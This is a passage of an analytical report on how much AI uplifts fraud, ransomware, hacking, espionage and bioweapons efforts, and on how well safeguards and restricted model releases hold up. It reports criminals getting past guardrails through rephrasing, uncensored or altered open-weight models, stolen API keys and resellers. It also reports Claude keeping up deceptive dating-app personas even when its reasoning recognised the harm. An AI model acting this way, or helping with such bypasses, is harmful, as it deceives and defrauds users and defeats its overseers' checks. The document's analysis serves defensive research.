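| Conversations in the invented personas' names | Claude, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Profile pictures | An image model from another company |
| Suggested replies for the human workers | A smaller model from another company |
| Live video calls and following users on social media | Paid people |
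| Collecting money | In-app purchases, some through outside payment companies |

Claude sent around 94 messages for each person reached, which replaced a lot of human labour. But about a quarter of the profiles users saw belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, call and social media follow. Their main job was to convince suspicious users that the app was authentic.

These workers did something AI could not do for the studio, but they did not necessarily limit the size of the fraud. If each of the 25,000 users had received a five-minute video call, the calls would have taken about 2,100 hours, or the working time of 26 full-time staff over the two weeks. The ratio of three personas to one real person implies a pool of very roughly 1,600 workers. The studio also reduced demand for calls by instructing the personas to deflect requests for them. Sometimes no worker was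 free and the system played a recorded video, but the studio could probably have grown a good deal by hiring a few more people.

AI may take over some of this work too. Williams recalls in *Acting in Self-Defense* that in early 2024 a finance clerk at the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated copies of senior executives. That was one call with a very large payoff, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could handle thousands of cheap calls with strangers.

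The studio had also chosen a fraud in which collecting the money was easy. Because its dating apps charged users to keep talking, it did not need the experienced staff who handle the last stage of a romance-baiting scam. It also needed no money mules, because each payment looked like an ordinary purchase. Anthropic does not report how much the users spent, so the number of people reached is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

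### Why victims pay ransoms

A ransomware gang has to persuade its victim to pay. Williams argues that AI has opened this business to almost anyone with a rented toolkit, a stolen password and a cryptocurrency wallet. Much of the organisation can also be rented. Established gangs supply the malicious software, a website for publishing stolen files and a payment system, while "affiliates" break into networks, negotiate with victims and typically keep 70 per cent of the ransom.

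If breaking in were the main obstacle, a large increase in attacks should have produced a large increase in income. It didn't in 2025. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the number of attacks that gangs claimed grew by 50 per cent. Chainalysis's first count of payments was about $820 million, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024. (It later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million, and expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million.)

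This is because fewer victims paid. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 78.9 per cent of victims paid in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. If these rates apply to the attacks gangs claimed, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, despite the extra attacks. Larger payments made up the difference.

The Record's sources offer several explanations. Companies have become better at recovering from attacks, and regulators discourage payment. Victims have also learned that criminals often break their promise to delete stolen data, and that paying once makes another attack more likely. Police have broken up several big gangs, and many of the smaller groups that replaced them use badly designed software whose damage victims can undo without paying.

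AI can make a gang's messages more fluent, but it can't give a new gang a record of keeping its promises. Gangs also partly share a reputation, because each broken promise makes victims less willing to trust other gangs. Extra attackers may therefore reduce every gang's chance of being paid. This lies between the two simple cases, since each attack has some chance of earning money, but that chance falls as attacks increase. Florêncio and Herley describe password theft similarly, with more thieves drawing on a pool of money that shrinks as banks respond.

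How much money the extra attacks of 2025 brought in depends on why fewer victims paid. If victims would have become less willing to pay anyway, gangs would have earned roughly $550 million without those attacks, about a third less than they did, so the attacks brought in some $270 million. But the totals are also consistent with the attacks themselves having made victims less willing to pay, in which case they may have brought in almost nothing.

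Earlier figures also show that ransomware income can change much faster than the number of attacks. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, counted about 25 per cent more incidents in 2023 than in 2022, but 77 per cent more money paid in ransoms.

The falling price of access to hacked networks supports the idea that breaking in is no longer the main constraint on ransomware gangs. Specialist hackers sell this access to the gangs. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures in The Record from the security firm Darkweb IQ. Chainalysis attributes the growing supply partly to AI. The sellers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 per cent of what victims paid in ransoms. That share understates the value of access, because many gangs break in for themselves, but a falling price is what one would expect if AI had made it easier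 to obtain access that was already plentiful.

Limits on ransom payments do not protect victims from the damage an attack causes. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. A company that refuses to pay may still have to shut its factories, so harm can rise even as gangs' income falls.

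### Aum Shinrikyo and state weapons programmes

For biological weapons, the remaining steps include getting materials, finding somewhere to work, keeping the project secret and holding a team together. Each group has some chance of completing these steps, and one group's failure mostly doesn't change another's chances, because would-be attackers don't compete for the same laboratory in the way that thieves compete for money mules. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of managing everything except the plan, and AI raises its chance of a workable plan from 10 to 30 per cent. Its overall chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The difficulty of the other steps keeps the risk low, but AI has still tripled it. AI would make no difference to the risk only if the group could not complete one of the other steps at all.

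AI can shorten a project only by the time it saves on the steps it speeds up. If a project takes twelve months and planning takes two of them, AI that plans instantly still leaves ten months of work.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme that investigators have found outside a government, but the programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines why. The research drew on long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

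Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks chemical weapons suited the cult better. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult was also a bad place to do science. A reader's notes on an article about the programme, posted on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), describe paranoid leaders who briefly dropped the main project to pursue the Ebola virus or a laser weapon. The scientists ate badly, slept too little and regularly took LSD.

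AI might have corrected some of the scientists' technical decisions, but it could not have made the leaders stick to a plan. It's hard to say which of the cult's problems mattered most, because it had them all at once and there are so few other cases. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, which is also worrying because repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. A group that tries ten times with a 0.2 per cent chance each time has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.6 per cent chance each time, the figure is nearly 6 per cent.

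Governments with far more money have had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa. She argues that success depends on management, the organisation of work and the social environment, as well as on having the right information and experts.

Secrecy is part of the difficulty. An Arms Control Association review of her later book says she links the American programme before 1969 with conditions that let scientists share knowledge and solve problems creatively, and the Soviet programme after 1972 with compartments that kept knowledge separate. Keeping a project secret from outsiders can therefore keep knowledge from the people working on it who need it. Openness was not enough either. The book's chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress,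 operational failure".

Management can matter so much because it affects every step, and small differences compound over a long project, as they do over a long hacking attack. In a project with ten steps, a well-run team with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each finishes 35 per cent of the time, while a badly run team with an 80 per cent chance finishes 11 per cent of the time. For the same reason, AI that slightly improved every step could have a large combined effect.

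Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect AI to remove the barrier. In January 2024, George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that new tools create new problems, and that solving these takes new kinds of expertise. This fits laboratory equipment that only specialists can use, but it may apply less well to AI agents, which can operate some tools themselves and explain others.

### AI as colleague and purchasing clerk

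Some of Anthropic's cases suggest that AI has begun to ease problems of organisation. A secret project that needs fewer engineers has fewer people to recruit, manage and trust. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, a conventional weapon. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

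The rocket's field test appears to have failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to ask why. AI did some of the work that colleagues would otherwise have done and probably shortened the time before the next attempt, but the group still had to build a rocket and fire it.

AI can also help people acquire materials. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for goods under European export controls and to write to suppliers in three languages. Browser agents collected prices for around 40 items per tender, which a clerk would otherwise have had to do. The activity was hard to detect because each request looked ordinary. The manager still needed to find a supplier who had the goods and was willing to sell them.

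Commercial services and laboratory robots, like the one an AI model used to assemble DNA, might do something similar for bench work, but there is little evidence for this so far.

People who already have laboratories face fewer of these barriers. In one of the five biological cases that Anthropic published, a grant application described access to high-containment facilities. In another, the researcher's group probably held samples of the virus it was studying. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm. But the need for materials and equipment would do little to stop someone in that position who did, and AI could help with the remaining steps. These barriers are therefore a better reason for confidence about isolated novices than about governments.

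### Espionage and sabotage

An attacker who doesn't want money avoids the cash-out problem. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator, apparently working for the state, who used AI throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. This material was useful as soon as the operator had it, without the need to frighten a victim into paying or to find mules and launderers to move the money.

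Spies have traditionally been limited by how much their analysts can read, and AI eases that limit too. The same operator used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In a separate case, a China-based user had Claude do the work of a team of analysts, turning sources in several languages into files on religious leaders.

Sabotage needs even less after the break-in. Florêncio and Herley suggested in 2011 that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit was good news, because getting away with a bank's money is much harder than "simply smashing things up". Banks had centuries of practice in resisting theft and fraud, but hospitals and power companies have no equivalent defence against someone who only wants to shut them down.

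## When AI replaces tools that already worked

Even when AI helps with an important step, attackers may already have had another way to do it. For example, a phishing email written by a chatbot may replace one a hired writer would have written. This substitution can make AI very common in crime without making crime much worse.

### Use, saving and added harm

Discussions of AI and crime often don't distinguish between how many attackers use AI, how much work it saves them, and how much extra harm results. Many attackers can use AI and save a lot of work without causing much more harm.

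Suppose 1,000 attackers each work 1,700 hours a year. An attack takes 8.5 hours, including 40 minutes spent writing messages. AI cuts the writing to 10 minutes, and 800 of the attackers start using it. They use the time they save to carry out more attacks, which succeed at the same rate as before and cost each victim the same amount.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Attackers who use AI | 80% |
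| Time saved on writing | 75% |
| Time saved on the whole attack | 6% |
| Yearly attacks per AI user | 212.5, up from 200 |
| Yearly attacks by everyone | 210,000, up from 200,000 |
| Extra harm | 5% |

If the other 200 attackers also took up AI, the extra harm would reach only 6.25 per cent. If AI users took the saved time off instead of carrying out more attacks, there would be no extra harm. But the result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. If writing took 8 of the 8.5 hours, the same 75 per cent cut would let each user carry out 3.4 times as many attacks, and total harm would almost triple.

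### Saxe's argument about software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Many people expected attacks to grow as quickly as AI's ability to find flaws. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argued that they would not. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers take the easiest route to what they want.
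2. Simple phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws already get most attackers most of what they want.
3. Most attackers are therefore not held back by the difficulty of finding new flaws, so making that easier changes little for them.

Saxe thinks chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes have caused far less fraud and misinformation than people predicted, even though they are almost free and take no special skill. Using new flaws to attack real targets takes more skill and equipment, so he expects attackers to adopt it even more slowly. He accepts that finding flaws may be the obstacle for some groups, and wants researchers to work out which groups.

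In a reply below the essay, a reader said that Americans' reported losses to online crime had grown about fivefold between 2020 and 2025. But the FBI's yearly figures showed that this growth neither proves nor rules out a contribution from AI.

### Attackers who avoid work

The best evidence for Saxe's first premise predates current AI. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines criminals who attack large numbers of computers at once. Such a criminal needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Writing a new exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing an old one takes very little. The old exploit earns less as people update their software, but the criminal has no reason to replace it until the income falls far enough.

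Allodi and colleagues derive the best time to switch:

> T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

Here *T\** is the wait before introducing a new exploit, *C* is the cost of developing it, and *M* is the number of extra computers it could reach. *r* is the income from each compromised computer, *λ* is how fast people fix the flaws, and *δ* is how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer when development costs more and shorter when the exploit reaches more new computers. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new computers, so attackers should rarely develop one.

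They tested these predictions on attacks that Symantec's security software had detected on more than a million computers, using data collected in July 2013. As predicted, attackers mostly stuck to one exploit per software version. Attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. In an earlier version of the research, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci found that an exploit typically lasted two years before another replaced it.

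In the one clear exception, attackers exploited two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, although the model predicts that they would need only one. The code for the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first with different variable names, so it took almost no work to write.

This exception matters for Saxe's argument, since attackers reuse old exploits because new ones are expensive, and AI may soon make new ones cheap. In the model, if the cost *C* falls to zero, attackers can add new exploits whenever they like, even ones that gain them little. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time in testing. An attacker would still have to make an exploit work reliably on many different computers, but much of the cost that justified waiting could disappear.

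Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge two explanations other than attackers avoiding work. Very few people may have been able to write exploits, or criminals may have had trouble finding those who could. The researchers think the first explanation fits poorly with the competitive markets in which criminals trade exploits. If either is right, though, AI could change attackers' behaviour more than the model implies, because it would supply the missing skill.

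### How few flaws attackers exploit

Saxe's second premise is that existing methods already work for most attackers. Attackers leave most known flaws alone. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports signs of exploitation for about 6 per cent of published flaws, and NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that puts the share at 5 per cent. Attackers often don't need malicious software either. CSIS reports that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved none, and that many attackers log in with stolen passwords.

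More recently, Garrity (2026), in the security firm VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45 per cent. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4 per cent of newly published ones, down from 2.7 per cent in late 2023. So the large increase in published flaws had not produced a similar increase in the number that attackers exploited, at least by June.

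Garrity also identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. This suggests that AI-found flaws are not unusually dangerous once published. But the rate is weak evidence about flaws that criminals find with AI, because criminals would have every reason to keep them secret.

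A low exploitation rate also doesn't prove that attackers have all the flaws they want. Many published flaws affect obscure software or give an attacker little control, so useful ones could be scarce even when the total is huge. Some attackers clearly do obtain new flaws, since exploitation of 23 per cent of the 495 exploited flaws began on or before the day the flaw was published.

Saxe's premise is also about most attackers, and they may not cause most of the harm. Suppose 95 groups each cause $1 million of damage a year using stolen passwords, and five groups that depend on new flaws each cause $19 million. If AI doubled the damage done by those five and did nothing for the other 95, total damage would rise by half.

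Even if Saxe is right about new flaws, attacks can still increase because AI makes it easier to exploit old ones. Britain's NCSC described the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 as attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster.

### What criminals say about AI

Criminals' conversations offer another way to check whether AI has changed their work much. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They closely read 600 randomly sampled threads, half of them spread across topics, and about 2,600 more that a language model had picked because they seemed to concern AI coding. The model's picks alone would have been very misleading, because AI coding was a small part of what forum members discussed.

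Until the end of 2025, AI mostly replaced things that criminals with some skill already did, such as looking up error messages and copying code from websites. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new security flaw. Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted much excitement but few reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on automation, including spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams.

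An update covering the first half of 2026 found that AI coding had become common, but Hughes and colleagues describe it as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush or profit multiplier". Forum members would announce projects they had finished with AI, then complain that they couldn't make money from them. Some were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

This looks a lot like substitution, with high use, some saving and little extra profit. However, victims' losses could rise even if criminals' profits don't. If AI makes criminal software cheap to produce, competition may push down its price, so that sellers earn no more while more people buy and use it. Forum members did report falling prices for software work in 2026.

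People who find a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would normally have led to guides and tools for sale, and they saw very few. That is a fair point about low-level crime, but the forums they studied are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, looked at a wider range of criminals, from beginners to members of invitation-only forums. They searched a security company's database and narrowed the 12,707 threads it returned to 163 relevant conversations among 1,661 people. They found growing curiosity about AI, but also doubts about whether it worked, what it would do to criminals' businesses and whether it would expose them to the police. Participants were trying to misuse ordinary AI products and to build their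 own. According to Hughes and colleagues, the conversations contained very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI.

Talk of AI is also concentrated in certain kinds of work. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum. AI was spreading quickly through communities that share hacking skills, stolen data and fraud techniques, but had barely reached those concerned with attacking banks and laundering money. This fits the idea that AI helps more with preparation than with cashing out, though people may use a tool without discussing it.

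| Study | Material | Data end |
|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | 163 conversations on 21 forums | July 2025 |
| Hughes and colleagues, main sample | 97,895 threads, about 3,200 read closely | December 2025 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments | January 2026 |
| Hughes and colleagues, update | 175,290 threads including the main sample, 575 read closely | July 2026 |

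All this evidence predates the autumn 2026 rise in attacks, and the conversations that Dupont and colleagues read are at least 16 months old. When the University of Edinburgh announced Hughes and colleagues' study in May 2026, Collier told industry "don't panic yet". He thought the immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which unskilled criminals could attack.

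### Old methods at lower cost

Doing a familiar thing more cheaply can still cause new harm, because some victims were previously not worth the effort. An attack pays, on average, when

> chance of success × gain from a success > cost of the attack

If an attack costs $50 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile only against victims who would yield more than $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the threshold falls to $500, and people who would yield between $500 and $5,000 also become potential targets. The earlier example, in which harm rose by only 5 per cent, left out these additional targets.

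AI can cut costs by much more than tenfold for some tasks, as it did for phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. The extra harm depends on how many people fall between the old and new thresholds and how much they lose. Counting attackers who use AI can't measure either.

CSIS expects attackers in the middle of the skill range to gain the most from AI. They know enough to check what it produces but have lacked the staff to work quickly or on a large scale. In one case from 2025 and 2026, a single person breached nine Mexican government agencies, directing every stage and using Claude Code and ChatGPT to investigate hundreds of servers and refine exploits. CSIS accurately treats such cases as faster versions of existing methods, but enabling one person to do the work of a team is still a large uplift.

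Attacking sooner also does more harm when owners are still fixing the flaw. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Suppose owners fix a steady proportion of the remaining vulnerable computers each day and have fixed 90 per cent after six months, which is slightly faster than the pace in research that Allodi and colleagues cite. Then about 22 per cent of the computers are still vulnerable after 120 days, and 36 per cent after 80. An attacker who uses the same exploit 40 days sooner therefore finds about two-thirds more targets.

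The VulnCheck figures don't show that AI caused the change. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication also stayed at about 200, so the speedup did not extend to the earliest attacks.

Persistence can matter as much as speed. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, a person who gives up after one try will almost certainly fail, while an AI agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, since all of them may fail against a well-protected computer, but an agent can also change its approach after each failure.

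The AI agent in a ransomware attack called JadePuffer rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). It also made basic mistakes. The model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack apparently left the victim's data unrecoverable. Mistakes like these can ruin the attacker's chance of being paid without making the victim any better off.

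### Comparing AI with ready-made tools

Many uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. That baseline can be misleading for crime, because criminals can also buy tools that do much of the work. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) calls attacks "commodified" when they rely on a mechanism already available in the attacker's surroundings, such as an exploit for sale.

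Suppose a beginner succeeds at an attack 5 per cent of the time with internet search, 20 per cent with a ready-made kit and 25 per cent with AI. In a trial that compared AI with search, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. For someone who would otherwise have bought the kit, the uplift is 5 points. If 80 per cent of would-be attackers would have bought the kit and the rest would have used search, the average uplift is 8 points.

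The same phishing results can also look alarming or unremarkable depending on the baseline. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Heiding and colleagues found the same ratio when comparing AI-written emails with ordinary spam, but no advantage over emails written by human experts.

Giving every control group a kit would also be a mistake, because beginners may not know where to buy one and sellers in criminal markets often cheat buyers. AI may be cheaper and easier to obtain than a kit even when it works no better. To estimate uplift for a particular kind of attacker, researchers need to know what that attacker would have used without AI, including what they could afford and whom they would have trusted.

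The kits are changing too. Once criminals have used AI to write a kit, its buyer benefits from AI without asking a chatbot, and a trial that uses the kit as its no-AI baseline won't measure that benefit.

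## Safeguards and restricted release

Attackers often can't use the AI model that produced an alarming test result. AI companies withhold some models from the public and sell others with filters, while researchers often test models without these restrictions. The restrictions could therefore explain why strong test results sometimes coincide with few attacks. But misuse of a well-guarded model would also be low if attackers had switched to another model or had never wanted what it could do.

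### One model with and without filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable as the version for general use. When Fable's safety classifiers flag a request about hacking or almost any topic in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos, which lacks the hacking filters, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

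In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. An accurate test of the underlying model could therefore be a poor guide to what a criminal with a Fable account could do. But an attacker's uplift comes from the best model that will help them, and the criminal would still get answers from Opus 4.8. Attackers have used Opus models in serious break-ins.

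Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the filters without finding a general method, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to take both products offline. They were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in over 99 per cent of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the order. This result is reassuring about that technique, but it doesn't show how well the filters would resist a new one.

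That month, OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, at first allowing only customers approved by the Trump administration to use it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI released it more widely in July, so the restriction could have delayed misuse by only a few weeks. Anthropic has kept Fable and Mythos separate for longer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes the two as sharing one underlying model, with Mythos available to organisations that pass a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

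Removing safeguards for a test is reasonable when the aim is to learn what could happen if they failed. To measure the effect of the safeguards themselves, researchers would have to give one group a model with safeguards and another group the same model without them. Active Site and RAND compared people with AI to people without it, so their trials can't show how much safeguards reduce uplift.

### Three explanations for low misuse

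Anthropic found no malicious hacking on any Fable or Mythos model between December 2025 and August 2026. Its only published misuse case involving these models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. All the other cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

This is weaker evidence for the filters than it looks, because there was little time for misuse to occur. Fable was on sale for a few days in June and then for July and August, about two of the nine months covered. Only approved customers could use Mythos. Because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's filters catch, some attempts to misuse Fable could also have been recorded as misuse of Opus.

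Even over a longer period, a low count would have three possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Evidence | The safeguard stopped attackers | Attackers went elsewhere | Attackers did not want the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests on the guarded model | Many | Many at first, then fewer | Few from the start |
| Misuse of other models after the safeguard is tightened | Little change | A rise | Little change |
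| Attacks that use the capability | Rare while no unguarded model offers it | Continue with other models | Rare even when an unguarded model offers it |

To tell these apart, investigators would need logs from several AI companies and the dates when each changed its safeguards. They would also need evidence from break-ins, because nobody holds central logs for open-weight models.

Some evidence suggests that hackers want the strongest models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. This is a good example of restricted access working, although one case is not enough to establish how common the demand is.

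Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, taking Fable offline would have done little to stop attackers, because they could get much the same help elsewhere. But Stamos was discussing the filtered product, so his argument doesn't show that Anthropic could safely sell the unfiltered one, especially since AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the leading models at developing attacks.

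### Prompt logs from criminals' computers

Cisco Talos, a security research group, has provided the most direct evidence of how safeguards perform against criminals. Its researchers collected records of conversations with AI from computers that hackers had used to run programs such as Claude Code and Gemini. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, concludes that guardrails gave little protection on any of the platforms and that most users got past them without sophisticated techniques.

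Some refusals held. One model would not run an exploit against a live website or build a form for stealing passwords, though the same user got help with other attacks. In another case, a model objected to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after the tool was finished. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, a Spanish-speaking hacker switched to an uncensored model that did. The hacker's AI agent then copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users. The company whose model refused would see a successful refusal in its logs, even though it did not protect the victims.

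The logs also include attacks that failed even though the model cooperated. In one, AI tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website and none worked. In another, a French-speaking operator with modest programming skills had a list of 9,180 computers to attack and collected data from 54 targets, about 0.6 per cent. Biasini found that users' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Novices could produce malicious software but struggled to improve it, while experts built sophisticated systems. Some would-be attackers would therefore still fail if every safeguard were removed.

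These hackers are not a representative sample. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that they had left their logs exposed by mistake, and more careful criminals may use AI differently. Somebody who gave up at the first refusal would leave little to find. The researchers mostly found people using commercial, cloud-based models, but they had searched for traces of those models. Some of the activity may also have been legitimate security testing. Biasini told Axios that this puts the models "in a tough spot", because they have to help people whose job is to look for flaws.

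Biasini's and Anthropic's results are mostly about different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's cases include many successful attacks that used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus despite their safeguards, as one would expect from the Talos logs. The only models on which Anthropic found almost no misuse were those with stricter filters or access limited to approved users. Talos published its study about a month after Fable returned, so its logs probably contain little or no use of Fable.

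### Other models, stolen accounts and resellers

An attacker whom one company blocks can turn to an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from these models, though many users lack the skill or the motive to do it. They may not need the skill, because others have already modified such models and made them available. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 open-weight models with altered safety training, downloaded tens of millions of times. Many downloaders may have had no criminal purpose, so the audit is evidence of availability rather than misuse.

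Switching to an open-weight model usually means accepting a weaker one. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but running or adapting the largest ones takes expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore predicts that the risk from these large models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. An earlier study by Cisco Talos found that uncensored models were of limited use to criminals because they needed so much computing power, and that many AI products sold for crime were scams. Many criminals abused ordinary commercial models instead.

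Some attackers steal API keys. Software uses these keys like passwords to connect to a commercial model, and they also determine who pays. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political organisations using only stolen keys for model access, and a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Stolen keys weaken account bans more than filters, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer but is still subject to the same filters as that customer's own use.

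Some AI services secretly send requests to a different model, which makes it hard to know which model somebody is using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to another model. It also says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers. A criminal who switched from Claude to Kimi could therefore still have been using Claude.

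A fall in one company's misuse count is ambiguous. Suppose attackers use its model in 1,000 attacks a year, of which 200 (20 per cent) succeed. The company then adds a filter that stops the model from helping with 800 of the attacks.

| What happens to the 800 blocked attacks | Attacks using the company's model | Successful attacks in total |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers give up | 200 | 40 |
| 600 go ahead with a weaker model (15% succeed) and 200 without AI (10% succeed) | 200 | 150 |
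| All go ahead with an equally good model from elsewhere | 200 | 200 |

The company sees an 80 per cent fall in every row, while the number of successful attacks falls by 80 per cent, 25 per cent or not at all. The filter is still useful in the middle row. Without AI, the 1,000 attacks would have produced 100 successes, so the filter halves the number of successes that AI adds, from 100 to 50.

### Hacking

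Safeguards probably explain much of the difference between the best hacking results and what most criminals can do. AISI switched safeguards off for its Zero Energy test, and Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Criminals who can't get unfiltered access to such models have to use weaker ones.

Safeguards and restricted release have not kept attacks rare. The ordinary models in Anthropic's cases helped individuals carry out attacks that would previously have needed a team, and Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. Safeguards may have kept the rise smaller, but no available count measures by how much.

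Safeguards are also a doubtful explanation for the weak result of RAND's trial. Refusals may have slowed the half of AI users who encountered them, but newer agents later solved the same challenges. The limits of the 2025 chatbots and their users were therefore probably a bigger obstacle.

### Fraud

Filters can explain very little of the gap in fraud, because most of the messages a fraudster needs are harmless when read alone. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including a few where it identified the harm in its reasoning.

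Monitoring whole accounts works better because it can reveal thousands of invented personas run by one business. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, many of which were disposable and came through resellers. Such bans raise a fraudster's costs and can interrupt a scheme, but this studio had already reached thousands of people before it was banned.

Refusals matter more when someone asks how to commit fraud. In AISI's tests of such requests, nearly all the most useful answers came from models with weakened or missing safeguards.

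### Biology

Safeguards explain little about the results of the biology trials. Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers, and in the screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better with AI even though the usual safeguards were in place.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, because few participants showed difficulty with them. That goes further than their evidence. They looked for signs of difficulty mainly in what participants wrote, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having no trouble. Many of the questions were also ordinary scientific problems, which a filter aimed at weapons might rightly allow. They argue more convincingly that an outright refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt a determined user to look elsewhere.

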